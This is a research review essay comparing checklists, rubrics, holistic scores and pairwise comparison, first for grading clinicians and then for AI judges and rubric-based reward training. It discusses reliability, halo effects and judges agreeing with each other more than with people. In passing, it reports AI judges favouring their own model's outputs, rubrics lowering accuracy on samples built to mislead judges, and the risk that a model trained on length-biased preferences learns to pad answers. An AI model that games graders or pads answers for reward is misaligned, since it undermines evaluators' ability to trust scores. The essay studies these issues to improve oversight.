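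Some checklists do detect expertise. Homer and colleagues cite a later study by Wood and Pugh, who tested doctors in their first four years of specialist training. Only one of the 27 stations had rating-scale scores that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. Perhaps trainees are still learning steps that experienced physicians skip. In the ultrasound study, senior consultants took a median of 17 minutes and interns took 35, but the consultants' median checklist score was 307 points and the interns' was 110. The items graded the images, so working quickly did not lower the consultants' scores.

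### Points for doing everything

A checklist that penalizes experts for skipping steps can also reward other candidates for doing every step. In "The risks of thoroughness" (1996), Cunnington, Neville and Norman put 96 medical students through eight stations. Examiners scored 39 students with detailed checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station, which they gave without first filling in a checklist. The two methods had the same agreement between raters, consistency between stations and correlation with a multiple-choice test.

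This paper, often cited against checklists, found that examiners could drop the checklist without losing reliability, which removes the main argument for tolerating its other faults. The experiment did not measure how much candidates gain by being thorough, so the argument that checklists wrongly reward thoroughness rests on reasoning about how points are awarded.

Suppose a checklist has 20 questions, of which five help to identify the patient's illness. An expert asks eight of them, including all five useful ones, and scores 40%. A student asks 16, including three of the useful ones, and scores 80%. If the examiner counts only the five useful questions, the expert scores 100% and the student 60%.

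The way examiners choose items makes such padding likely. Chumley writes that experts vary greatly in what they ask a given patient, so a checklist ends up with the items everyone agrees on, such as when the symptoms started. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* cites a review by Gorter and colleagues of 29 papers, of which only 41% described how the checklist was developed and only three reported using published evidence.

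Shorter checklists of better items seem to help. *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014) compared short and long checklists in an examination of 155 final-year medical students in Chicago. The short lists kept the items that help to tell one diagnosis from another. Actors playing the patients recorded these items more accurately (kappa of .84, against .75 for the long lists), and the items separated strong students from weak ones better (.42 against .28). Cutting items did not make the examination as a whole less reliable (.53 against .50), and most of the benefit was in what the remaining items measured.

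Examiners can also keep minor items but give them fewer points. Homer and colleagues rescored a British final examination, replacing its designers' weights with simple, nearly equal ones. The result changed for eight candidates, or 3%. That is about 30% of the candidates near the pass mark, assuming a tenth of the class falls there. The designers' weights also brought checklist scores closer to examiners' overall grades, but this is evidence of validity only if one already trusts those grades.

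According to Pell and colleagues, the main licensing examination in the United States dropped its history-taking checklist because the checklist did not separate candidates well. ECFMG's *Test-taking Reminders for Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Examinees* (2012) warned graduates of foreign medical schools that unfocused questions would waste testing time and might lower their scores.

### Checklists that guide surgeons

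The most famous medical checklist is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. It has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. It does not score anyone. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements at the same hospitals may have contributed.

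Five years later, Urbach and colleagues published a larger study of 101 hospitals in Ontario. It covered more than 200,000 operations and compared deaths in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with deaths in the three months after. Adjusted mortality went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with a halving like the one Haynes and colleagues had seen.

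One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks, as the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the study. In 2012, Levy and colleagues had already reported on 142 operations at a children's hospital in the United States. Records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision checklist every time, but observers in the operating rooms saw no team carry out all 13 items, and the average was about four. This shows that a completed checklist can be very poor evidence that anyone did the work. It does not prove that the same thing happened in Ontario, where mortality was also lower to begin with and so harder to reduce.

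### From clinicians to language models

A rubric in a model's instructions resembles a surgical checklist, but the same rubric in an AI judge's prompt resembles an examiner's scoring sheet. The surgical studies are therefore not evidence for grading AI outputs by checklist. The examination studies are more relevant, though some of their lessons apply better than others.

Rewarding thoroughness is probably riskier with AI. A student with six minutes at a station cannot ask every possible question, and ECFMG's warning relied partly on that time limit. A language model can easily add ten more recommendations to an answer, and longer AI medical answers do earn more rubric points. An AI answer that addresses only what matters could therefore score lower than a longer one, much as the family physicians scored lower than students.

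Homer and colleagues favor grouping related checklist items partly because a long list of isolated behaviors overloads an examiner who must watch and score at once. This strain matters less for an AI judge, which can reread a finished answer for every criterion, so there is one less reason to keep rubrics short. But answers still earn points for meeting irrelevant items, however carefully the judge checks them.

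It is less clear that the success of global ratings will transfer to overseeing AI outputs. In most of these studies, the examiners were clinicians who knew far more than the candidates. An AI judge, or a person working outside their own field, may have less relevant knowledge than the model being graded. The novice raters in the veterinary study gave fairly consistent global ratings, but that is weak evidence that they recognized good work.

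Examiners at a station also see what the candidate does, while someone grading an AI's report may see only the finished text. A statement in the report that its author checked every citation is about as reliable as a tick on a surgical form. A better criterion would require the report to give the passage in each source that supports the claim, so the judge can look it up.

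## Do AI judges grade more accurately criterion by criterion?

The usual argument for having AI judges grade criterion by criterion is that it simplifies their task. *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026) argues that an overall score requires the judge to combine many considerations into one number, which takes a strong model, whereas judging a single criterion is a smaller and easier task.

Researchers have tested this argument on finished essays and answers whose writers were not trying to exploit the judge. Asking about each criterion in a separate request helped some older judges but made little difference to newer ones. The content of the criteria seems to matter more than the number of requests. Separate scores can also show where a piece of work is weak, even when they rank work no better than an overall score.

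### Overall scores and trait scores

The evidence at first appears to favor overall scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five language models' marks on almost 40,000 essays with human marks. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 when it gave each essay one overall score, 0.41 when it scored three traits and 0.32 when it scored six.

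However, these figures come from three collections of essays. American schoolchildren wrote the essays with overall scores, and learners of English wrote the others. The human markers also used six levels for the overall score and nine for each trait. Scoring by trait rather than overall may therefore explain little of the gap.

Agreement also varied widely across the six traits. The model's agreement with people was 0.57 on cohesion, nearly as high as for overall scores, but only 0.20 on grammar. Its grammar marks were off by an average of 1.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and almost all of that error came from marking too harshly. A constant offset lowers kappa even if the model ranks the essays correctly. Five essays were enough to detect the harshness, so Kucia and colleagues suggest measuring it on a small human-marked sample and correcting for it. This correction would not change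 how the model ranks the essays.

Each model also marked the same essays with a short prompt and a long one, which makes for a fairer comparison. For overall scores, the short prompt gave only the scale, while the long prompt included the full rubric. All five models agreed more closely with people when they had the rubric. The best model's kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.60, and it matched the human score exactly on 47% of essays, up from 17%. Without the rubric, its scores also bunched together more.

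For trait scores, the short prompt named the traits and the long one described each score level. The added detail lowered agreement in seven of ten comparisons, and the best model's agreement on six traits fell from 0.32 to 0.24. Kucia and colleagues suspect that detailed descriptions of several traits interfere with each other when a model has to apply them all at once.

Huynh and colleagues compared overall and requirement-by-requirement scores on the same outputs. Three experts had scored 250 responses to written instructions, giving each an overall mark from 1 to 5 and a yes or no for each requirement in the instruction. GPT-4o's overall marks correlated with the experts' at a Kendall's tau of 0.54, and the share of requirements it counted as met correlated with theirs at 0.46. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.47 and 0.45.

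Overall scores matched the human grades slightly better, but each format was compared with a different set of grades. The experts' overall marks and their counts of requirements met agreed at only 0.53, so a judge that copied one perfectly would still look mediocre against the other. This may be partly because the count weights every requirement equally, so meeting minor ones can offset a major failure.

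For essays, Huynh and colleagues used a stricter rule to turn trait scores into a ranking. One essay outranked another only if it scored at least as well on every trait and better on at least one. An essay with marks of 5, 5, 5 and 2 would not outrank one with 3 for everything, and disagreement over a single trait could change whether one essay outranked another. Huynh and colleagues conclude that strict rules tend to lower agreement between AI judges and people. That is plausible, but they used only one rule for essays and another for instructions, so they did not separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the task.

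They also suggest that separate scores help most when the overall rubric is complicated. On the essay task with the most complicated rubric, GPT-4o's overall score had an agreement of 0.44 with human scores, and four of its five trait scores had higher agreement. On two tasks with simpler rubrics, agreement for its overall score was 0.70 and 0.63, and none of the eight trait scores had higher agreement. But Llama's overall score had higher agreement than all five of its trait scores even on the complicated task, so the explanation does not fit both models.

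### One request or many

If long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other, scoring each trait in a separate request should help. The alternative is batch scoring, where the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a verdict on every criterion in one response. Batch scoring is still analytic, although some researchers call it holistic.

Huynh and colleagues found that separate requests greatly improved the judges' agreement with the experts on the instruction task. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.46 with separate requests and 0.17 in a batch, and Llama's figures were almost the same. In a batch, the judges strongly favored answering "yes". On essays, separate requests gave Llama significantly better agreement on 11 of 13 traits and never significantly worse. GPT-4o did better with separate requests on six traits and worse on four.

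Newer judges don't show this pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three recent models grade 1,021 essays, answers and conversations, for a total of 5,003 verdicts. These came from nine datasets with human ratings, including chemistry answers, HealthBench responses and essays by English learners. Each model applied the same criteria both in separate requests and in batches.

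Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), 16 were near ties and seven were inconclusive. The other four showed a clear difference, two favoring each method. Batches raised accuracy by about six points for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the learners' essays. Separate requests raised accuracy by about five points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and for Gemini on assistant replies. The essay results are more reliable because only they passed the study's main correction for multiple comparisons.

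The format did change individual verdicts. Depending on the judge, switching formats altered between 12% and 24% of them, while repeating an identical batch altered between 7% and 14%. But about as many verdicts became wrong as became right. (Eight days separated the two sets of runs, so updates to the models may have caused some of the changes.)

A likely reason for the conflict with Huynh and colleagues is that newer judges reason before they answer, so they can consider the criteria one at a time even within a batch. This is a guess, because Rao and Callison-Burch did not run any judge with its reasoning switched off.

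Rao and Callison-Burch's essay results also count against the idea that scoring six traits together hurt Kucia and colleagues' models. The learners' essays come from the same collection, and two of the three judges did worse when they scored the traits separately. The judges were also harsher than people again. People gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, but none of the three judges did so in more than about 4% with separate requests. All three still marked well below the human level in batches. Rao and Callison-Burch think the human raters may have followed conventions that are missing from the written criteria. If so, dividing up the requests differently would not supply those conventions.

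Grading each criterion in a separate request took almost five times as many requests as grading in batches, but it cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, largely because a judge writes out its reasoning for every criterion either way. A developer can therefore afford to try both formats on a sample with human ratings.

### What the criteria contain

Examples can improve a judge's grading more reliably than a change of format, at least with some models. When Huynh and colleagues added context and three sample essays to each separate request, GPT-4o agreed better with people on all 13 essay traits. On word choice, for instance, tau rose from 0.45 to 0.55. With Llama, the same additions significantly improved two traits and worsened three. Adding context and examples made no clear difference on the instruction task, where the examples came from other instructions and so did not illustrate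 the requirements being graded.

AI judges can misgrade even a single yes/no criterion if it is worded awkwardly. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response made up of follow-up questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving an explanation. Splitting the rubric further would not have helped, because the judges were already grading only one criterion, but a positive wording such as "answers without asking for more information" might have.

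Poor criteria can make a judge less accurate than having no criteria. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better response from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another test, on 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics tended to cover surface features such as format and length and miss unstated requirements, such as whether the task was feasible.

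Even a sensible rubric can draw a judge's attention away from whatever the rubric leaves out. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics improved accuracy on ordinary samples but reduced it on samples designed to mislead the judge.

Careful editing can make generated rubrics useful. Malaquias et al. base their scoring on Recursive Rubric Decomposition, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that overlap or conflict. Its developers found that the refined rubrics made judges more accurate. Because the method also removes criteria, this result doesn't show that splitting alone helps.

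### Splitting the answer or the reference

Splitting can also fail because the judge splits the wrong text. In Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, judges decided whether a reference answer supported another answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported.

Zhang tried four ways of reaching this verdict. An overall judge considered correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together. A second judge split the answer into claims and checked each one against the reference. A third split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered them, and a fourth did both. The table gives their accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions whose answers need several facts.

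| Judge | Overall verdict | Splits the answer | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 69.8% | 55.0% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

Splitting the answer did worst because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what the answer left out. Suppose a reference says when Congress passed the Thirteenth Amendment and when the states ratified it, and an answer correctly gives only the date of ratification. A judge that checks only the answer's claims will pass it, while a judge that checks each of the reference's claims will find that one has no match. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference.

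The overall judge's prompt mentioned completeness and the answer-splitting prompt did not, which could have made the comparison unfair. But when Zhang added completeness to the answer-splitting prompt in a smaller test, the gap remained.

All four judges tested were slightly more accurate, by 0.5 to 3 points, when they split the answer into claims than when they gave an overall verdict on questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Wrong answers to these questions contradict the reference. Checking claims one by one is a reasonable way to find false statements, though it misses omissions.

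These results are more favorable to rubrics than some people assume when they cite them as evidence for holistic scoring. A rubric resembles the split reference because its author lists what a good answer should contain before the judge sees an answer. In Zhang's main test on ASQA, splitting the reference beat the overall verdict by 12.5 to 21 points and used less than 30% more text.

The size of that advantage depends on the labels. Zhang made the incomplete answers by taking half of the facts in each benchmark answer, so the task was almost the same as checking the reference fact by fact. Zhang also labeled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but not exhaustive. Under that more lenient standard, the order reversed. Splitting the answer gave 54 or 55 correct verdicts, the overall judge gave 52 or 53, and splitting the reference gave 50 to 52. The differences are tiny and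 rest on one person's labels, but they illustrate the choice between a strict and a lenient standard. Requiring every fact in the reference suits a safety checklist, where every item matters, better than a question that a short answer can settle.

### The halo effect in AI judges

An AI judge's trait scores can agree well with human trait scores even if the judge has barely considered the traits. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) studied 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, that trained raters had scored overall and on ten separate traits. When they asked GPT-4.1 to score the complexity of the language, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human complexity scores. When they asked only for an overall score, the correlation with human complexity scores was higher, at 0.93. For the writer's willingness to communicate,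 the correlation with human scores was 0.34 when GPT-4.1 scored that trait and 0.91 when it scored the essay overall.

The human scores make it hard to tell how strongly this result favors overall scores. The raters gave their overall mark first, and their scores for these aspects correlated with it at 0.98 or more. Any good overall score would therefore predict all of them, whether the overlap comes from a halo effect or from real skill. The pattern was also weaker in the other models. Llama 3.1 70B predicted complexity better when asked about complexity (0.81) than when asked for an overall score (0.76).

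AI judges seem to tie their separate scores closely to an overall impression. In Huynh and colleagues' essay tests, agreement between GPT-4o's overall ranking and the ranking from its separate trait scores was between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.59 to 0.68 for the corresponding human rankings. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because different people gave the two kinds of human score, while one judge gave both kinds of AI score. Rao and Callison-Burch cite Feuer and colleagues (2025), among others, on related effects in AI judges.

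GPT-4o's trait scores matched its overall scores just as closely when it scored each trait in a separate request as when it scored them in a batch, perhaps because it still read the whole essay each time.

Bannò and colleagues devised a better test of whether a judge can tell traits apart. They put every aspect on a common scale and compared each score with the same essay's average:

gap = the essay's average standardized score − its standardized score on one aspect

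Suppose an essay averages one standard deviation above the mean across all aspects but is at the mean for accuracy. Accuracy is then a relative weakness, with a gap of 1, even though the writer is as accurate as the average learner. A judge that repeats its overall impression for every aspect produces gaps of zero, so it finds no relative weaknesses.

Bannò and colleagues then checked whether judges found the same large gaps as the combined human ratings. Their measure runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes false alarms more than misses. Random guessing would score about 12. On relative weaknesses, GPT-4.1 scored 34 and a single human rater scored 31. On relative strengths, GPT-4.1 scored 32 and the human rater scored 35. Two human raters together scored higher on average than any of the models.

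So the separate scores contain a little information about individual traits. They could show someone overseeing an AI system that an otherwise good report has weak evidence. But a high correlation with human trait scores is poor proof that a judge can identify such a weakness.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor outputs from its own model, may be hard to remove by grading criterion by criterion. Chen and colleagues regard it as a property of the judge that persists when the prompt changes. The bias can also enter through the criteria. They report that in ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, quality estimates were too high when the same model wrote the rubric and scored the outputs, and that human-written rubrics avoided this problem.

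### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Averaging helps AI judges less than it helps human markers, because AI judges tend to make the same errors. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets with graded scales, the AI judges agreed more with each other than with the human ratings. On assistant replies, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between two judges and 0.31 between a judge and the human ratings.

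Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a fast model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. On Jev's 84 most confident wrong verdicts on graded scales, the three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time with separate requests and 97% in batches. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Taking the middle verdict of several judges never clearly beat the best single judge.

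Human raters disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of the criterion. Even so, a developer who saw four AI judges give the same confident verdict would have no warning that people might see the case differently.

Han and Kim tested whether making AI judges agree more also makes them more accurate. Developers often treat disagreement among judges as a sign that a rubric is unclear, which suggests that they could improve the rubric by increasing agreement, without collecting human ratings. Han and Kim had five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade news summaries, medical answers and chat replies that people had already rated, using 129,770 grading requests in total.

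A language model first split each rubric into small criteria. The judges then graded a trial set, which showed which criteria they disagreed about most. The language model read the disputed outputs and the judges' reasons, then rewrote those criteria. Where possible, it added examples of outputs that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. For comparison, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

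On news summaries, the procedure raised agreement among the judges, as intended, from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can handle more than two raters. Rewriting criteria other than the disputed ones left agreement at 0.57, so the gain depended on which criteria were rewritten. But the judges' average score came no closer to the experts' ratings of the summaries. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.50 before the changes and 0.49 after, and the 95% interval for the difference, −0.04 to +0.02, allows for a small gain or a small loss.

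Rewriting a criterion so that AI judges agree on it can make some of them less accurate. Suppose a criterion says that a summary should be "relevant". Three judges take this to mean that it includes the main points, and two take it to mean that it leaves out minor ones. The rewritten criterion says "includes the main points", and all five judges now agree. If the experts meant that a summary should leave out minor points, two judges have switched from the right reading to the wrong one. You can't tell from the judges' verdicts alone which reading the experts meant.

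The procedure had no clear effect on medical answers or chat replies. On HealthBench it changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which applied to 15% of the answers, so even a real improvement would have been hard to see. Three of the five judges and the model that rewrote the criteria were versions of Claude, which may favor wordings that Claude models interpret the same way. The result is one clear case in which consensus improved but accuracy did not, and it doesn't show that clearer criteria never help.

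On news summaries, rewriting the undisputed criteria led to slightly better agreement with the experts (0.52) than rewriting the disputed ones (0.49), though the difference could be due to chance. A developer who chose between the two rubrics by how well the judges agreed with each other would have picked the one that matched the experts less well.

Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous criteria, then using a small set of human ratings, or the instructions the human raters received, to decide what those criteria should mean.

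## Do experts judge AI work better with a rubric or by comparing two outputs?

Developers who want to check AI judges against human ratings must first decide how to collect those ratings. Experts can score each output with a rubric or choose the better of two outputs (comparative judgment). In the most direct test so far, lawyers matched the intended order of quality more often when they compared outputs than when they used rubrics, and each judgment took less than half the time. But the better outputs were nearly always longer, and length may explain much of the advantage.

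### Turning choices into scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that people are better at telling two things apart than at putting a value on one. Comparison also removes a common source of error, which is that some markers are stricter than others. A strict marker and a lenient one may give the same essay 50 and 70 but agree that it is better than another essay.

Researchers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a strength s and assumes that:

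probability that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose judges prefer report A to report B in three of four comparisons, and report B to report C in two of three. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, so the strengths are 6, 2 and 1. The model predicts that A would beat C 6/7 of the time, or 86%, although nobody has compared them. Real choices are rarely this consistent, so a program calculates the strengths that fit them best.

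Strengths of 60, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions, because only the ratios matter. The scores therefore don't show whether the three reports are all excellent or all useless.

### The record in schools

Early results from schools showed very high reliability. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported a figure of 0.97 after 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays. They used an adaptive method, in which software picks each new pair based on earlier results, and this tends to exaggerate both the spread of scores and the reliability. Bramley and Vitello later tried adaptive and random pairs on the same 150 English essays. According to Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, the reported reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairs and 0.72 for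 random ones, but the scores from random pairs predicted pupils' results in other English assessments better.

Comparison can still be reliable if judges make enough choices. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analyzed 101 sets of comparisons from a range of fields and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough.

Benton and Gallacher asked whether putting two essays side by side improves judgment. They took the ordinary marks that seventeen examiners had already given the 150 English essays and turned them into artificial comparisons, in which the essay with the higher mark from a given examiner "won". Scores from the artificial comparisons predicted pupils' other results about as well as scores from real ones. The benefit of comparative judgment therefore seems to come from collecting many judgments and combining them statistically,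 which examiners could also do with ordinary marks.

Comparing outputs can take longer than scoring them with a simple rubric, without giving better results. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested several methods on English essays by 16-year-olds. Markers took 3.7 minutes to compare two essays and 8.9 minutes to mark one with the full mark scheme. But they needed ten comparisons per essay before both the reliability and the correlation with pupils' marks on a similar essay passed 0.7. For 1,000 essays, that would take 304 hours, compared with 149 hours for marking each essay once. Having three markers give each essay only a broad level for content and another for technical accuracy would take 157 hours, about half as long as comparison, and did at least as well as comparison.

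### JudgmentBench: 51 lawyers, two methods

Studies like these lack an independent measure of quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by setting the quality ranking of the outputs in advance. They took 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to draft a closing checklist for a stock purchase. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria.

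Claude Opus 4.6 then did every task at three levels of quality, with prompts for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience and alternated between two methods. On one task, a lawyer used the rubric to score three outputs, one from each level. On the next, the lawyer compared three outputs in pairs and chose the better one in each pair, with no ties allowed. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

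| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all judgments on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in the intended order, judgment by judgment | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The gap looks enormous in the first row but modest in the second, since guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The difference comes from pooling. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time when each lawyer is right two times in three, but only a little over 60% of the time when each is right 54% of the time. The actual results were similar, with pooled comparisons putting two levels in the intended order on 91% of tasks on average and pooled rubric scores doing so on 57%.

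The correlation is relevant to a developer who pools many experts' judgments to rank models. Someone who asks one lawyer to choose between two drafts can expect the lawyer to pick the better one closer to 66.9% of the time, assuming the intended order is correct.

### How much of the advantage is length?

The excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Choosing the longer output every time would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers clearly didn't follow that rule, or they would have scored far above 66.9%, but they may have leaned on it when short of time. Benton and Gallacher's judges got through about 300 words a minute. At that speed, a lawyer could read fewer than 600 words in 1.9 minutes, and the two outputs typically differed in length by about that much. (Each output appeared in two pairs, so later choices required less reading.)

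Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by reversing the difference in length between the outputs. For 300 of the earlier comparisons, they kept the excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the new pairs. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

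To put a number on the effect, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else about the pairs had changed. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

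On the same assumption, lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs were equally long. That is barely above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the rubric figure is not corrected for length.

The lawyers' preference for longer outputs may not be a bias. A longer memo may deal with more exceptions, and the rewritten outputs may have been better as well as longer. In the original comparisons, a larger gap in length did not make lawyers more likely to prefer the better output. Benton and Gallacher found that comparison favored long essays no more than ordinary marking did, though their judges were experienced markers of that exam. If the lawyers' preference is a bias, however, a model trained on their choices could learn to pad its answers.

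### Were the rubrics a fair test?

The rubrics did poorly largely because most criteria didn't distinguish between quality levels. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs from different levels on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even against intermediate outputs, excellent ones earned more points only 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. The lawyers' total scores varied widely, so the ties didn't result from every output getting nearly full marks.

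A more likely cause is that the rubrics measured only part of what the prompts varied. Yang and colleagues checked 84 items from five of the rubrics and matched 67 to one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness. An output could therefore analyze an issue more deeply without earning another point. The lawyers' comparisons beat these rubrics, but a rubric with more criteria for depth and nuance might have done better.

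Yang and colleagues also suggest that experienced lawyers recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to write down in advance. If that were the main reason comparing worked better, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from it, but they gained the least. Those with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order 55.7% of the time by comparing and 50.6% with rubrics. For those with four to seven years, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this may be chance. Senior lawyers may also have had a different idea of excellent work from the one in the prompt.

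### AI judges on the same outputs

Eight AI judges also graded the legal work, and all eight came closer to the intended order when comparing two outputs than when using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0% of the time with comparisons and 46.5% with rubrics. GPT-5.4 matched it 59.9% and 42.7% of the time. Opus beat the lawyers by a wide margin, but a strong preference for long outputs would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that Opus is a better judge of legal work.

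GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing because of the points it deducted for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. Across the three quality levels, from intermediate to excellent, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. When Yang and colleagues ignored the deductions, the excellent outputs outscored the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Ignoring them made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

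The penalties may have been justified. If GPT-5.4's deductions were correct, the "excellent" outputs contained more errors, and the intended order is doubtful. A lawyer choosing between two memos in two minutes could easily miss an invented fact. The separate deductions at least show which passages to check.

### GDPval: comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses comparison for a much wider range of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, nursing and law. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation ranked unlabeled work from AI models and a human professional, and gave detailed reasons. A model's score is how often its work beats or ties with the professional's.

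Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet two experts agreed only 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It did worse on outputs from the strongest OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' tendency to favor their own responses.

A judge can also use a rubric when comparing two outputs. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an AI judge reads the task's rubric and then chooses between an AI system's work and the expert's. Three AI judges gave the same verdict on 72% to 77% of pairs, but AI judges often make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts were right.

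### What a choice leaves out

A win or loss doesn't show how good the work is, and a win rate counts all losses the same. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work. Most often, these experts called the output acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better.

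A win can also mislead, and this is the greater danger for oversight. If two answers to the patient with chest pain both fail to mention an ambulance, a judge who has to pick one will still name a winner, but both answers would fail a rubric criterion that requires mentioning it. Comparing an output with a professional's work helps only to the extent that the professional's work is sound. Anyone deciding whether an output is safe to use needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking.

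Experts who only choose between two outputs also leave no record of their reasons. GDPval partly makes up for this with written explanations, which Patwardhan and colleagues used to find that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they failed to follow instructions. But a reader can't tell whether an expert checked the citations if the explanation doesn't mention them, whereas a rubric can require a verdict on them. Yang and colleagues suggest having experts use a rubric to guide their comparisons instead of adding up its points, and other researchers are trying to derive rubrics from experts' choices.

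## Do rubric scores train better models than overall scores?

Models trained on rubric scores have usually outperformed models trained on overall scores from a judge with no rubric. The benefit seems to come more from giving the judge criteria than from scoring each one separately. In the best-known comparison, a single score from a judge that had read the whole rubric worked slightly better as a reward than the sum of separate verdicts on each criterion. The size of the benefit is uncertain because researchers often measured success with other rubrics, and sometimes with the same judge that had supplied the rewards.

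### How the training works

A language model writes a rubric for a prompt, such as a medical question, often working from a good answer. The model in training then writes several answers, and the training judge scores each one against the rubric. An update makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts.

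A common update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It converts each score into an "advantage":

advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the judge scores four answers 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The update pushes the model strongly toward the first answer and away from the last, and has little effect on the other two. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. Even when the judge records which criteria an answer met, the update uses only the total score.

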